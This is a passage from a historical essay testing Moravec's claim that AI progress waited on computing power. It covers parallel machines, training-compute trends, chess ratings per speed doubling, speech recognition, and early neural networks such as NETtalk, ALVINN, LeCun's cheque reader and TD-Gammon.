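Hanson brought up the best-known of the parallel machines, the Connection Machine, which DARPA also supported. Its second model, the CM-2, linked tiny processors in a grid, and a handful of AI laboratories received versions with 4,096 processors. Moravec spent a 1992 sabbatical at the manufacturer, Thinking Machines, trying to run his robot-mapping program on one.

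The program needed two grids of data, one for the sensor readings and one for the map, and had to realign them repeatedly. Each realignment moved data between processors, which was the CM-2's slowest operation. Moravec tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS, or some 10,000 instructions a second from each processor. The workstation on his desk ran at 20 MIPS, so two of them would have been as fast. He reported that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories "got very little use".

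His example was a single program that was badly suited to the machine. The CM-2 did well at problems where each processor mostly needs data from its neighbours, such as simulating the stresses in a solid object. But Moravec thought the problem was general. He wrote that special-purpose machines in robotics usually took about five years before the hardware and compilers worked well enough for real vision research, and by then an ordinary computer could do the job for less. He estimated that ordinary computers doubled in power every 18 months in the 1980s, or about tenfold in five years. So a special-purpose machine had to start out more than ten times as fast as an ordinary computer to have any advantage by the time it worked.

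The claim is false if it refers to the best machine in the field, at least for the 1980s, but the owners of such machines could not use all of their peak speed. The CM-2 also shows that a programmer may be able to use only a small part of a computer's nominal power, which counts against the view that power is nearly sufficient. Moravec needed a better program or a differently designed computer, and more processors of the same kind would not have helped him much.

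Moravec and many others also got more computation by running learning programs on a few dozen ordinary workstations at a time, for weeks over the holidays. Thirty 20-MIPS workstations running for two weeks execute about 7 × 10¹⁴ instructions, which would take a 1-MIPS computer 23 years. They could not control a robot this way, because the workstations' owners complained when their machines slowed down.

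### Training computation before 2010

The total computation in a finished project can thus grow much faster than the speed of any one machine. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated this total for 123 milestone systems that learn from data. They used training compute, the number of operations in a system's final training run. They found that it doubled every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 29 months.

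Doubling every 21 months over the thirty years of Moravec's freeze gives about 17 doublings, an increase of more than 100,000 times. If these figures are taken at face value, the computation used for learning systems grew as fast as Moravec's "general computer power", while the computers that AI researchers used barely improved.

Both can be true, because the amount of computation depends on running time as well as speed. On Sevilla and colleagues' fitted line, a milestone system needed about 700,000 operations in 1960 and about 80 billion in 1990. At a million operations a second, the 1960 system would take less than a second and the 1990 system just under a day. Longer running times could therefore account for almost the whole increase, even without faster computers. By 2010 the line reaches 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, which would take more than six years at that speed.

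The early systems therefore used very little of the computing power available to their designers. This supports the ideas-first view, since somebody in 1960 could have trained a network for a whole night, but apparently nobody with a milestone result had found a reason to. However, Sevilla and colleagues count only the final run. A researcher who needs a hundred day-long trials to get a program right occupies a computer for over three months. On these figures, learning research began to reach the limits of a 1-MIPS machine in the 1980s.

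The trend before 2010 is also much less certain than the later one. It rests on 19 systems, about one every three years. Older papers with few citations are harder to find, and Sevilla and colleagues expect that a larger collection would make the early doubling time slightly longer. They also included only systems with an explicit learning component, which excludes most of the programs the field's leaders worked on in those decades, such as the Logic Theorist, SHRDLU and MYCIN. The data are therefore almost no help in estimating how much computation symbolic AI used.

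Newer data have not settled the question. The research institute Epoch AI has expanded the collection to over 3,700 systems, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses a version from November 2026. Epoch counts whole-number operations for some older systems that did little floating-point arithmetic, so its early and late figures do not measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) warns that its least certain estimates may be too high or too low by a factor of 30. With so few early systems, one or two such errors could noticeably change the slope. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a 2024 update, confirms that growth changed markedly around 2010 but recalculates only the later trend.

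### How far researchers fell behind

Moravec's premise is easiest to defend as a claim that AI researchers' machines fell behind the fastest computers. In 1960 a well-equipped AI group could use an IBM 7090, one of the fastest computers on the market. In 1976 the Cray-1 supercomputer was about 80 times as fast as a KL-10 and 400 times as fast as the KA-10 that many laboratories still had. In 1986 a Cray-2 was 400 times as fast as a Sun-3. From the mid-1970s until about 1987, the typical AI program in an American university ran on a processor of between 0.3 and 2.5 MIPS, though a few well-funded groups had more power than they could easily use. Over the same years, computer memories grew, researchers got computers of their own, and it became practical to leave a program running for days.

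## Did the fields with more computing power advance faster?

Moravec named chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering as fields that kept access to the largest computers while other AI researchers had about 1 MIPS. If computing power determined the rate of progress, programs in these fields should have improved steadily through the decades of stagnation. Oil companies and spies kept most of their results secret, but chess programmers published theirs, and chess has a numerical scale of ability for comparing people and machines.

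That scale is the Elo rating. According to Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points in a series of games between them. A player needs a rating of 2200 to be called a master and 2500 to be a grandmaster. The world champion Garry Kasparov peaked at 2851.

### Chess from MANIAC I to Deep Blue

In the mid-1950s, scientists working on nuclear weapons wrote a chess program for MANIAC I, a computer that executed about 10,000 instructions a second. They shrank the board to six squares by six and left out the bishops. *A Short History of Computer Chess* reports that the program still needed twelve minutes to look four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) and would have needed three hours with bishops. In 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program playing complete games on an IBM 704, though Moravec wrote that it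 "played atrociously".

Most early programmers tried to imitate how people think about chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, credits the Northwestern University program of the late 1970s with first showing that speed might work better. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him within ten years. Levy won the deciding match in 1978 by 4.5 to 1.5, but the game he lost was the first any master had lost to a computer, according to *Chess and Informatics*.

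Special-purpose circuits then made chess programs much faster. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, examined about 200 positions a second as an ordinary program and about 160,000 with its own hardware, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In the early 1980s Belle and Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer, became the first programs with master-level ratings. An earlier version of Cray Blitz had saved time by ignoring moves that looked unpromising. *Computer Chess and Search* reports that the time saved was often not worth the risk, and that the Cray was fast enough for the programmers to drop this shortcut while keeping most of the program's time-consuming chess knowledge. The faster machine made a simpler method practical, as Moravec would have expected.

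Deep Thought, built by Hsu and other students at Carnegie Mellon, beat a grandmaster in a regulation game in 1988. Its IBM successor, Deep Blue, examined 200 million positions a second and beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997.

Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer needs 16,000 instructions to examine one chess position, which made Deep Blue equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. Hsu, who designed its chips, put the figure at up to 40,000 instructions, or 8 million MIPS. Hsu also counted 480 chess chips, while Moravec counted 256. By either estimate, Deep Blue did the chess work of more than a million Sun-3 workstations. Moravec also took the match as support for his estimate of the brain's power, by assuming that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess. But nobody knows the right fraction, so the match does not test the estimate.

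### What each doubling of speed was worth

Ken Thompson measured the value of deeper search by having Belle play against itself, with one copy searching one ply deeper. In his experiments and similar ones by other programmers, an extra ply usually added 200 to 250 rating points. Hsu wrote that four more plies multiply the number of positions by about a thousand, which is ten doublings. One ply therefore requires about 2.5 doublings of speed, and at 200 points per ply, each doubling adds about 80 points.

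The Deep Blue team planned its hardware assuming that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points to the machine's chess rating. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings and speeds of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase.

| Evidence | Points per doubling |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue team's planning assumption | 60 |
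| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 73 |
| Self-play with one extra ply, at 200 points per ply | 80 |
| Self-play by the program Zugzwang with extra processors, 1994 | 109 |
| Self-play by the program TechMate with extra time, 1988 | 156 |

The self-play figures are the least reliable. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) showed that earlier experimenters had played too few games, often only twenty per match, to measure the gain with any confidence. He had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games and found diminishing returns: an extra ply added 169 points at a depth of six plies but only 84 at twelve. Self-play may also exaggerate the gain, because two copies of a program have the same blind spots and the shallower one cannot exploit the deeper one's.

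Even on the lower figures, speed was the largest single contributor. In Moravec's chart, the best programs rose from about 800 points in 1956 to just over 2,700 in 1997, a gain of about 1,900, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew by a factor of ten million. Seven tenfold increases at 200 to 242 points each would add 1,400 to 1,700 points, or roughly 75% to 90% of the gain.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how chess programs would have played if their computers had also stopped getting faster. Thompson and colleagues found that the speed of chess programs grew by an average of 38% a year. Over thirty years, that multiplies speed by about 16,000, which adds 840 to 1,000 rating points. Without those points, Deep Thought, rated 2552, would have played at about 1550 to 1700, the level of an ordinary club player. This is Moravec's best evidence that a field could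 stagnate because its computers did. The estimate assumes that programmers confined to slow machines would not have compensated with better methods, but later programs have played far better on old computers than any program did at the time.

### What the programmers added

Counts of positions per second also don't measure how well a program chooses which positions to examine. Deep Blue searched about 40 billion positions for each move. With 30 options at every ply and no alpha-beta pruning, that would have covered about seven plies. With pruning, it searched about twelve plies in every direction and up to 40 along forcing lines, where a player has few sensible replies.

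Quiescence search was another large improvement. A program that stops looking ahead just after its queen captures a pawn will count the pawn as a gain, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Quiescence search continues through such captures until the position is calm. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with this method played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. The method multiplies the number of positions searched by only two to four, while four more plies multiply it by up to a thousand. It therefore improved play as much as a computer 250 to 500 times as fast would have.

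Programmers had both methods by the late 1970s. Hsu described all later chess machines as clones of the Northwestern program "in one way or another". So in the twenty years before Deep Blue's victory, the basic design changed little while speed increased enormously. That fits the hardware-first view well if the remaining improvements were small, but the people who built the machines disagreed about whether they were.

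In 1990 Hans Berliner, who led the Hitech chess project at Carnegie Mellon, concluded with his colleagues that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion "in any foreseeable time". That year, Hsu's group projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 plies. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two projections. It beat the world champion within seven years, but Hsu put its performance in the match at about 2875. He thought six games were too few to take even that figure seriously.

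Hsu himself had become more sympathetic to Berliner's view. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov, in 1996, by 4 to 2. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov had by then found gaps in the machine's chess knowledge, and he won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. When he redesigned the chip for the rematch, he put as much adjustable knowledge on it as he could and made speed the second priority. The team also worked on chess knowledge instead of software changes that could have made the machine two to four times as fast. By the estimates from real chess history, the extra speed would have added about 60 to 150 rating points.

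The two matches don't show whether this was the right choice, because the 1997 machine was also about twice as fast as its predecessor. Regan rated both players by comparing their moves with the choices of a much stronger later program. Deep Blue scored 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997, with a margin of error of about 200 points each time. Kasparov scored 2585 in 1997, when he lost the match. That was far below his usual level, though the margin of error was even wider.

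A hardware fault in early 1997 allowed a better test of chess knowledge, because it slowed a single Deep Blue chip to roughly the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The chip won all ten games against two leading programs. Hsu took this as good evidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger in play between machines. By the team's rule, a 200-point advantage was equivalent to a tenfold increase in speed.

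But the slowed chip did much more computing than its opponents to search the same number of positions. It examined between 140,000 and 350,000 positions a second. At 40,000 instructions per position, an ordinary computer would have needed 5,600 to 14,000 MIPS to do this, and the personal computer had a few hundred at most. Much of the chip's advantage came from knowledge that took too much computing for its opponents to use. Berliner had contrasted knowledge with search depth, but in Deep Blue both depended on computing power.

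The contribution of opening books, stored lists of good first moves, is harder to assess. Moravec listed them among the causes of progress, along with stored endings, better scoring of positions and "a handful of good ideas". Self-play experiments cannot measure the effect of opening books if both copies of the program use the same one, as they did in Heinz's. Grace (2013) examined chess and other problems in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* and estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Hardware would then account for half to two-thirds of the combined gain, somewhat less than the chess ratings alone suggest.

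### Speech recognition with and without mainframes

Speech researchers at different institutions had very different computers. In 1971 the planners of ARPA's five-year speech programme asked for a system that could understand spoken sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary, taking a few times as long as the speaker did. They assumed a computer of about 100 MIPS, which no AI laboratory had.

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy program met the accuracy target in 1976 on a PDP-10. Its designers combined every sentence its restricted grammar allowed into one network of about 15,000 states, and the program followed only the most promising paths through it. Harpy needed about 28 million instructions for each second of speech. A PDP-10 with a KA-10 processor took more than a minute to run them, but a 100-MIPS computer would easily have kept up with the speaker. The planners had allowed for roughly ten times as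 much computation as Harpy needed, which favours the ideas-first view, although the narrow grammar made the task much easier than recognizing ordinary conversation.

IBM's researchers could use a method that needed more computation. The Bakers' statistical program took about an hour to decode one sentence on a mainframe. If this was a 9-MIPS machine, the program executed about 32 billion instructions. A KA-10 would have needed a full day per sentence, even with no other users. James Baker had developed the approach as a student at Carnegie Mellon, so the idea did not depend on IBM's mainframe. But IBM's group could test about two dozen sentences in the time a group with a KA-10 would need to test one, so it would learn much faster.

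Faster hardware accounts for only part of the improvement that followed. A 500-MIPS computer, which Moravec considered typical for AI in 1998, would have taken over a minute to execute those 32 billion instructions, while a person can say a sentence in about five seconds. By 1997 the Bakers' company was selling a program that kept up with dictation and had a vocabulary 23 times as large. Better programming must therefore have reduced the computation per sentence at least tenfold.

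Moravec's main example from speech was a different program, Sphinx-II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. It recognized several thousand words from any English speaker. The hardware was close to what ARPA's planners had asked for 21 years earlier, which suggests that their estimate was reasonable for a less restricted task than Harpy's.

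Sphinx-II had only about four times the computing power that Harpy would have needed to keep up with a speaker. Much of the difference between them came from training. A learning procedure had set Sphinx-II's statistical tables using hundreds of hours of recordings made by thousands of volunteers at the university. This training required both a lot of computing power and a lot of recorded speech, so the example supports both Moravec's view that faster computers made learning practical and Feigenbaum's view that programs had known too little.

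### Reading print and proving theorems

Moravec's account of character reading follows the same pattern. He wrote that programs able to read most printed text began to appear at the end of the 1980s, as ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS. Programmers built the detectors for parts of letters in these programs by hand. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best programs learned everything from examples.

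The dates fit the spread of affordable software better than they fit the first success. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil's company introduced a machine that used a minicomputer to read ordinary print, in many typefaces, aloud to blind people. It was large and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A reading program also doesn't have to be fast to show that its method works. If it takes one minute at 10 MIPS, it takes ten minutes at 1 MIPS, which is only inconvenient. Speed mattered more for the later programs, because training on many examples takes much more computation.

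Moravec's example from theorem proving was EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. By his figures, the five-week run took about 150 trillion instructions, and he estimated that a human brain does that much computing in a second and a half. On that estimate, the mathematicians had enough raw computing power but, unlike EQP, could not use it for long chains of exact symbol manipulation.

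The proof is a single result, though, and Moravec had no record for theorem proving like the chess ratings, which show how ability changed with each increase in speed. One proof also cannot show how much of the success came from the computer and how much from the program's strategy for choosing which equations to combine.

### Five fields in one study

Thompson and colleagues tried to measure the effect of computing power more systematically. For each of five fields, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for.

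| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather forecasting, three days ahead | Temperature error falls by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Offshore oil exploration at BP | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |

The straight lines mean that steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. If AI in general also needed such growth, researchers spending thirty years on computers of roughly constant speed would have severely slowed progress.

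The percentages don't measure the share of progress that computers caused, because computing power grew almost every year and so correlates with anything else that improved over the same period. The average error in three-day US temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Over those years forecasters bought much faster computers and got far better satellite observations, so a line fitted to computing power alone includes the benefit of both. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for computing implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

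They give two reasons to think the relationship is causal. First, engineers in these fields run experiments, such as giving a forecast program two hours instead of one to see whether the forecast improves. Second, organizations kept paying for larger computers, which they would have been unlikely to do if the machines had not helped. These are good reasons to believe that extra computing power improved results, but they do not show how much of the historical improvement it caused.

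Progress in a field can also lead researchers to use more computing power, as happened with Go. In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. The method improved Go programs considerably and worked well on many processors at once. Two years later MoGo's developers moved their program to a supercomputer. The new idea gave people a reason to obtain more computing power, and anyone who relies on the correlation alone will credit the computer with the benefit of both.

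The study is also of limited use for testing Moravec's claim about 1960 to 1990. The analysis of Go starts in 1990, and BP's computing figures start in 1999. The protein-folding result rests on five systems, because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information. Weather forecasting is not AI, which leaves chess as the only AI field in the study with data from the decades of stagnation.

### Hanson's selection objection

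In 1998, Hanson raised a more basic problem with Moravec's examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought progress there depended on faster computers. They had instead chosen problems they thought depended on how much a program knew, and they attributed their slow progress to the amount of knowledge they had to encode. If they were right, the fields Moravec listed would improve with computer speed, but that would be no reason to expect the same of the other fields.

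This objection is serious because nobody assigned computers to fields at random. A chess programmer who borrowed a supercomputer for a tournament could expect a better result within days, while a researcher writing down common-sense facts had nothing to run on one. The fields that could benefit most from faster computers therefore had the most reason to seek them, so comparing those fields with the rest of AI will overstate what faster computers would have done for the rest.

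Publicity also affected who got the computers. Moravec noted that computer companies sponsored chess because a winning program brought them millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Some of the supercomputers that chess programmers used were only being tested before delivery to the nuclear weapons laboratories. So chess got some of its computing power for reasons that had little to do with whether AI research needed it. This weakens Hanson's objection slightly, but companies would not have kept sponsoring chess if the faster machines had lost.

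Moravec answered only that intelligence needs enormous computing power as well as knowledge. That may be true, but it restates his theory instead of giving evidence from the fields these researchers had chosen. His own examples support a better reply, which is that researchers were poor judges of what was holding them back.

Experts in computer chess and speech recognition underestimated what computation could do. Early chess programmers tried to copy human thought, McCarthy expected master-level play to require programs that recognized chess ideas, and Berliner was still calling for more knowledge seven years before Deep Blue won. In speech recognition, most of the Bakers' colleagues thought that programs needed hand-written rules of English, but a statistical method that required far more computation did better. Hanson's researchers may have made the same mistake about common sense and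 reasoning, but two examples do not show that they did.

A fair test would have given a group working on one of the avoided problems powerful computers and enough time to find new methods that could use them. Japan's Fifth Generation project came closest, but its engineers had committed to logical inference from the start.

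## Neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s

Neural networks are a better test than the Fifth Generation machines. Researchers had a working method for training them by 1986, mostly lost interest in it during the 1990s, and came back to it around 2010 with far faster computers. If computing power was the limit, the methods of the 1980s should have succeeded on the later machines with little change. If ideas were missing, researchers should have needed new methods first. On the knowledge-first view, the old methods should have succeeded once someone had collected enough examples, because a network gets its knowledge from examples.

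### How backpropagation works

The method was backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a network should change to reduce the error. For example, in a network with two weights, a hidden unit between the input and the output receives an input of 1 multiplied by weight A. The output unit receives the hidden unit's result multiplied by weight B. Each unit uses the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), to turn the number *s* it receives into a number between 0 and 1. Both weights start at 1, and the correct output is also 1.

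1. The hidden unit receives 1 and passes on 0.731. The output unit receives 0.731 and answers 0.675, which is 0.325 too low.
2. The slope of the sigmoid at the output unit is 0.675 × (1 − 0.675) = 0.219, so a small increase in what the unit receives raises its answer by about a fifth as much. Multiplying the error by the slope gives the unit's error signal, 0.325 × 0.219 = 0.0713.
3. Weight B should change by this signal times the number that came through it, 0.0713 × 0.731 = 0.052.
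4. The signal then travels back through weight B, which multiplies it by 1, and through the slope of the hidden unit, 0.731 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.197. This leaves 0.014. The input was 1, so weight A should rise by 0.014.

With both changes, the network outputs 0.684, slightly closer to 1. Training repeats these steps over many examples. In a larger network, each hidden unit adds up the signals that come back from all the units it feeds.

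The obvious alternative to backpropagation is to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network to see whether the answer improves. *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer* (Witbrock and Zagha, 1989) gives figures for comparing the two methods on a network with 13,826 connections. For each example, backpropagation takes about 58,000 arithmetic operations, or 4.2 per connection. Nudging every weight would take 13,826 runs and about 380 million operations. For a network of this size, backpropagation therefore gave the same speedup as a computer 6,500 times as fast.

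Backpropagation was invented years before it became well known. Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing the general method in 1970 and Paul Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Schmidhuber has long argued with other pioneers about who deserves credit, but the early dates matter here regardless. He estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. The method may have had to wait for cheaper computing, but Linnainmaa was not writing about neural networks, and few neural network researchers could have known of his work.

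### Why the early layers barely learned

Backpropagation worked well with one hidden layer but usually badly with many. Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter explained why in his 1991 diploma thesis. As the error signal passes back through each layer, it is multiplied by a weight and by the slope of a sigmoid, which is never more than 0.25.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, reported typical weights for their network, NETtalk. They started training with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3, and the trained weights had an average size of 0.8. NETtalk had only one hidden layer, but suppose a longer chain of units had weights of 0.8. Each layer would then shrink the signal to at most 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 of its former size, and after ten layers it would be

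0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

of what it had been. The earliest weights would change ten million times more slowly than the last ones. With a starting weight of 0.3, the signal would fall to less than a 400,000th after only five layers. Real layers contain many units, whose signals add up, so the shrinkage is usually less extreme. Large weights cause the opposite problem. A weight of 8 can double the signal at every layer, which makes it about 1,000 times too large after ten.

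More computing power helps little with this problem. If each extra layer makes the first weights learn five times more slowly, a computer a million times as fast can train only eight or nine more layers in the same time. The same arithmetic applies to the combinatorial explosion, and it supports the ideas-first view in both cases.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published their own remedy, a design called long short-term memory (LSTM), in 1997. It includes units that feed back into themselves with a weight of 1 and a slope of 1, so the signal keeps its size however many steps it travels. By 2016 Google was using LSTM networks to translate between languages. Schmidhuber notes that computing had to become another 1,000 times cheaper before this could happen.

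### NETtalk and the machines that trained it

NETtalk learned to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound for the middle one, which a commercial speech synthesizer played. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained it on 1,024 words of a six- or seven-year-old's conversation. At first it babbled, using the same vowel sound for every vowel and the same consonant sound for every consonant. Its speech was understandable after ten passes through the words, and after fifty it got 95% of the sounds right. It got 78% right on 439 further words from the same child.

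Nobody had to write pronunciation rules for NETtalk, so it fits poorly with the view that people must supply a program's knowledge by hand. But the computer limited what Sejnowski and Rosenberg could try. During training on a VAX, a network with 10,000 weights processed about two letters a second. They chose a seven-letter window partly because they could train a network of that size in a few days, although they knew it missed clues further away in the sentence.

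In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) offers a hardware explanation for why backpropagation caught on late. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most networks used units with only two possible outputs, because multiplication was slow and a program can handle zeros and ones by adding. Backpropagation cannot use such units, because a function that jumps between values has no useful slope. LeCun thinks units with smooth outputs became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps per second.

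That threshold is probably too high. NETtalk's original computer, a Ridge 32, trained about 50,000 connections a second, or roughly 100,000 multiply-and-add steps. Hinton's own computer in 1986 did fewer than 100,000 floating-point operations a second. The Ridge was about as fast as a VAX, and the KL-10 of 1975 was faster, by Moravec's figures. Someone who knew the method and had a KL-10 to themselves for a few days could probably have trained a network like NETtalk ten years earlier. LeCun's point works better as a claim about convenience, because a method that takes up a whole machine for days will attract fewer people than one that runs on everyone's desktop computer.

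NETtalk became the standard test of training speed. Witbrock and Zagha collected results for the version with 13,826 connections, and these give the time for one pass through their 12,022 examples:

| Machine | Connections trained per second | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sun-3 workstation | 10,000 | 4.6 hours |
| VAX-11/780 | 27,000 | 1.7 hours |
| Sun-3 with an arithmetic accelerator | 34,000 | 1.4 hours |
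| Ridge 32 | 50,000 | 55 minutes |
| Convex C-1, a small supercomputer | 1.8 million | 92 seconds |
| Cray-2 | 7 million | 24 seconds |
| Warp | 20 million | 8 seconds |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 40 million | 4 seconds |
| IBM GF11 | 901 million | 0.2 seconds |

By 1989, the best machine trained this network 90,000 times as fast as an ordinary Sun-3. The difference was far larger than one would expect from their MIPS figures, because training consists almost entirely of arithmetic that a computer can do in parallel.

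### Driving with Warp

Carnegie Mellon's Warp shows what researchers could do with the extra speed. Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues (1988), in *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed*, first gave each of Warp's ten processors a tenth of the network, so the processors had to exchange results at every layer. In a better version, nine processors each ran the complete network on different examples, while the remaining one added up the changes and adjusted the weights. This worked because a single example changes the weights so little that a program can safely process several before adjusting them.

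The new program trained 17 million connections a second, 340 times as many as the Ridge 32. That is about 72 million FLOPS, or nearly three-quarters of Warp's theoretical peak. A Warp cost $350,000, as much as 35 Sun-3s, but it trained about fourteen times as many connections per dollar as the Sun-3s would, even if they all had accelerators. Moravec's complaint about special-purpose machines doesn't apply well here. Even the CM-2, which had disappointed him, was good at this job. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that a newer program for it was at least ten times as fast as the one in the table.

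Pomerleau and colleagues used Warp to teach a network to follow roads. A converted Chevrolet van carried Warp, a video camera and a laser rangefinder. The network took in 1,125 brightness and distance values and indicated where the road was. It had 105,084 connections. Training it with forty passes through about 50,000 simulated road pictures took 3.5 hours on Warp, or about five hours including the time to produce the pictures, so the group could train a new version overnight. The Ridge 32 would have needed seven weeks. A successor to this network, ALVINN, steered the van along real roads.

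This is strong evidence for the hardware-first view, because the same method went from impractical to routine on a faster machine. But the group also needed a better way to divide up the work, and it avoided a shortage of training examples by having a computer draw them, which is easier for roads than for most things a network might learn.

### The fastest machine of 1989

Before working on IBM's GF11, Witbrock helped train networks at Carnegie Mellon to recognize spoken digits, which took around 10,000 passes through a large set of recordings. A typical run on the Convex C-1 lasted about a week, so a researcher could try about fifty ideas a year, on a task far easier than recognizing ordinary speech. The GF11 was 500 times as fast and could in principle have cut each run to twenty minutes.

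In practice, the machine was difficult to use. Only 356 of its 566 processors were working properly in August 1989, and the disks were not working at all. Hardware errors were so common that Witbrock and Zagha's program checked for absurdly large weight changes and replaced them with zero. The processors could not divide, so the program had to look up sigmoid values in a table.

Witbrock and Zagha also had to change the learning procedure. Each processor worked on its own examples, and the program adjusted the weights only once per pass through the whole set. A program that adjusts the weights after every example can learn NETtalk in ten passes, with about 120,000 adjustments. The GF11 would make only ten adjustments in as many passes, and could hardly learn as much from them. It could do about 450 passes in the time Warp needed for ten, but Witbrock and Zagha conceded that it might still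 take longer to learn the task. Adjusting the weights every 512 examples would have cut its speed to roughly 180 million connections a second. For some speech networks, however, Witbrock had found that less frequent adjustments worked better.

Other speech researchers got further with less exotic parallel hardware. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes "heroic efforts" by two groups that built their systems from signal-processing chips and transputers, which are processors designed to work together. Their networks were competitive with the best existing methods for identifying speech sounds, but that gave other laboratories little reason to build special hardware.

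### Reading cheques

The most successful networks of the period recognized handwriting. After LeCun joined Bell Labs in late 1988, he developed a convolutional network, which moves small filters across a picture to detect features such as edges. A filter that covers 5 × 5 points has 25 weights however large the picture is, because it uses the same weights everywhere. Later layers combine these features into larger shapes and ignore small shifts in position. The network has far fewer weights to learn, so it needs fewer examples. Researchers had to invent this design, which made much better use of slow computers.

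LeCun's network read handwritten digits from US postcodes very well. AT&T and its subsidiaries had put such networks into wide use by the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade, a system from his team was reading 10% to 20% of all bank cheques in the United States. Neural networks had this large commercial success while most machine-learning researchers were giving up on them.

Training was still slow. LeCun says that a typical research workstation of the 1990s ran at about 10 million FLOPS and that a simple digit network could take weeks to train. This fits the earlier example, in which a training run took 18 trillion operations. Such a workstation would have needed three weeks to complete it.

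### Why fast chips did not change the field

LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs spent a decade building chips for neural networks. The best known, ANNA, could run a network of 130,000 connections in about a thousandth of a second, some 500 times as fast as the best workstations, and read postcode digits with similar accuracy. Another, Net32k, could do 320 billion simple operations a second. Both came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and cheques, but the company dropped them in favour of software on ordinary signal-processing chips.

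ANNA increased speed 500-fold, but only for running networks that researchers had already trained on other computers. It did not shorten training, which took weeks, so the increase could have little effect even if the field lacked speed.

ANNA was also too imprecise for ordinary training. It stored each weight in 6 bits, which allows 64 different values. If these values are spread evenly between −2 and 2, neighbouring ones are about 0.06 apart. In the two-weight example, backpropagation computed a change of 0.014 in weight A, which such a chip would round to zero. Running a trained network takes much less precision. Sejnowski and Rosenberg randomly altered NETtalk's weights and found that about 4 bits per weight would have been enough to run it.

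The chips ran networks faster than anyone needed. Judging by the figures, a workstation took about half a second per character, and a good signal-processing chip could beat that with much less effort than a specialized chip required. LeCun concluded that the performance of a whole system matters more than raw speed. An earlier Bell Labs chip had already illustrated this, since it could calculate faster than the rest of the computer could supply it with images. Within two years of ANNA, chips with rewirable circuits could run the same networks equally fast.

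Special-purpose chips also limited researchers to the networks the designers had in mind, when the main task was to find out which networks worked. Nor could a faster chip provide more training examples, and before the internet, large labelled collections existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech. So the chips' failure is weak evidence against the hardware-first view. The field lacked cheap, flexible computing power for training, and the ANNA chip did not provide it.

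### A network that made its own examples

Gerald Tesauro at IBM avoided the shortage of examples with TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network took a position as input and estimated each side's chance of winning. After every move, backpropagation adjusted the network to bring its previous estimate closer to its new one. At the end of the game, the actual result took the place of the new estimate. Over many games, the results influenced the estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening.

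Schmidhuber dates master-level play by TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon network, to 1994. Tesauro needed no human expert to label positions, because the computer generated them itself in more than a million games. TD-Gammon is the strongest evidence from this period that a shortage of knowledge can be treated as a shortage of computing power.

Backgammon also suited TD-Gammon's method of learning from games against itself, because the rules are exact, a game is short, and the board shows everything a player needs to choose a move. A computer can play a million games against itself and learn who won each one, but a conversation has no winner to learn from. Schmidhuber groups TD-Gammon with the programs that beat the best players of chess and Go in the 2010s, which used far more computing power.

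### Rival explanations of the decline

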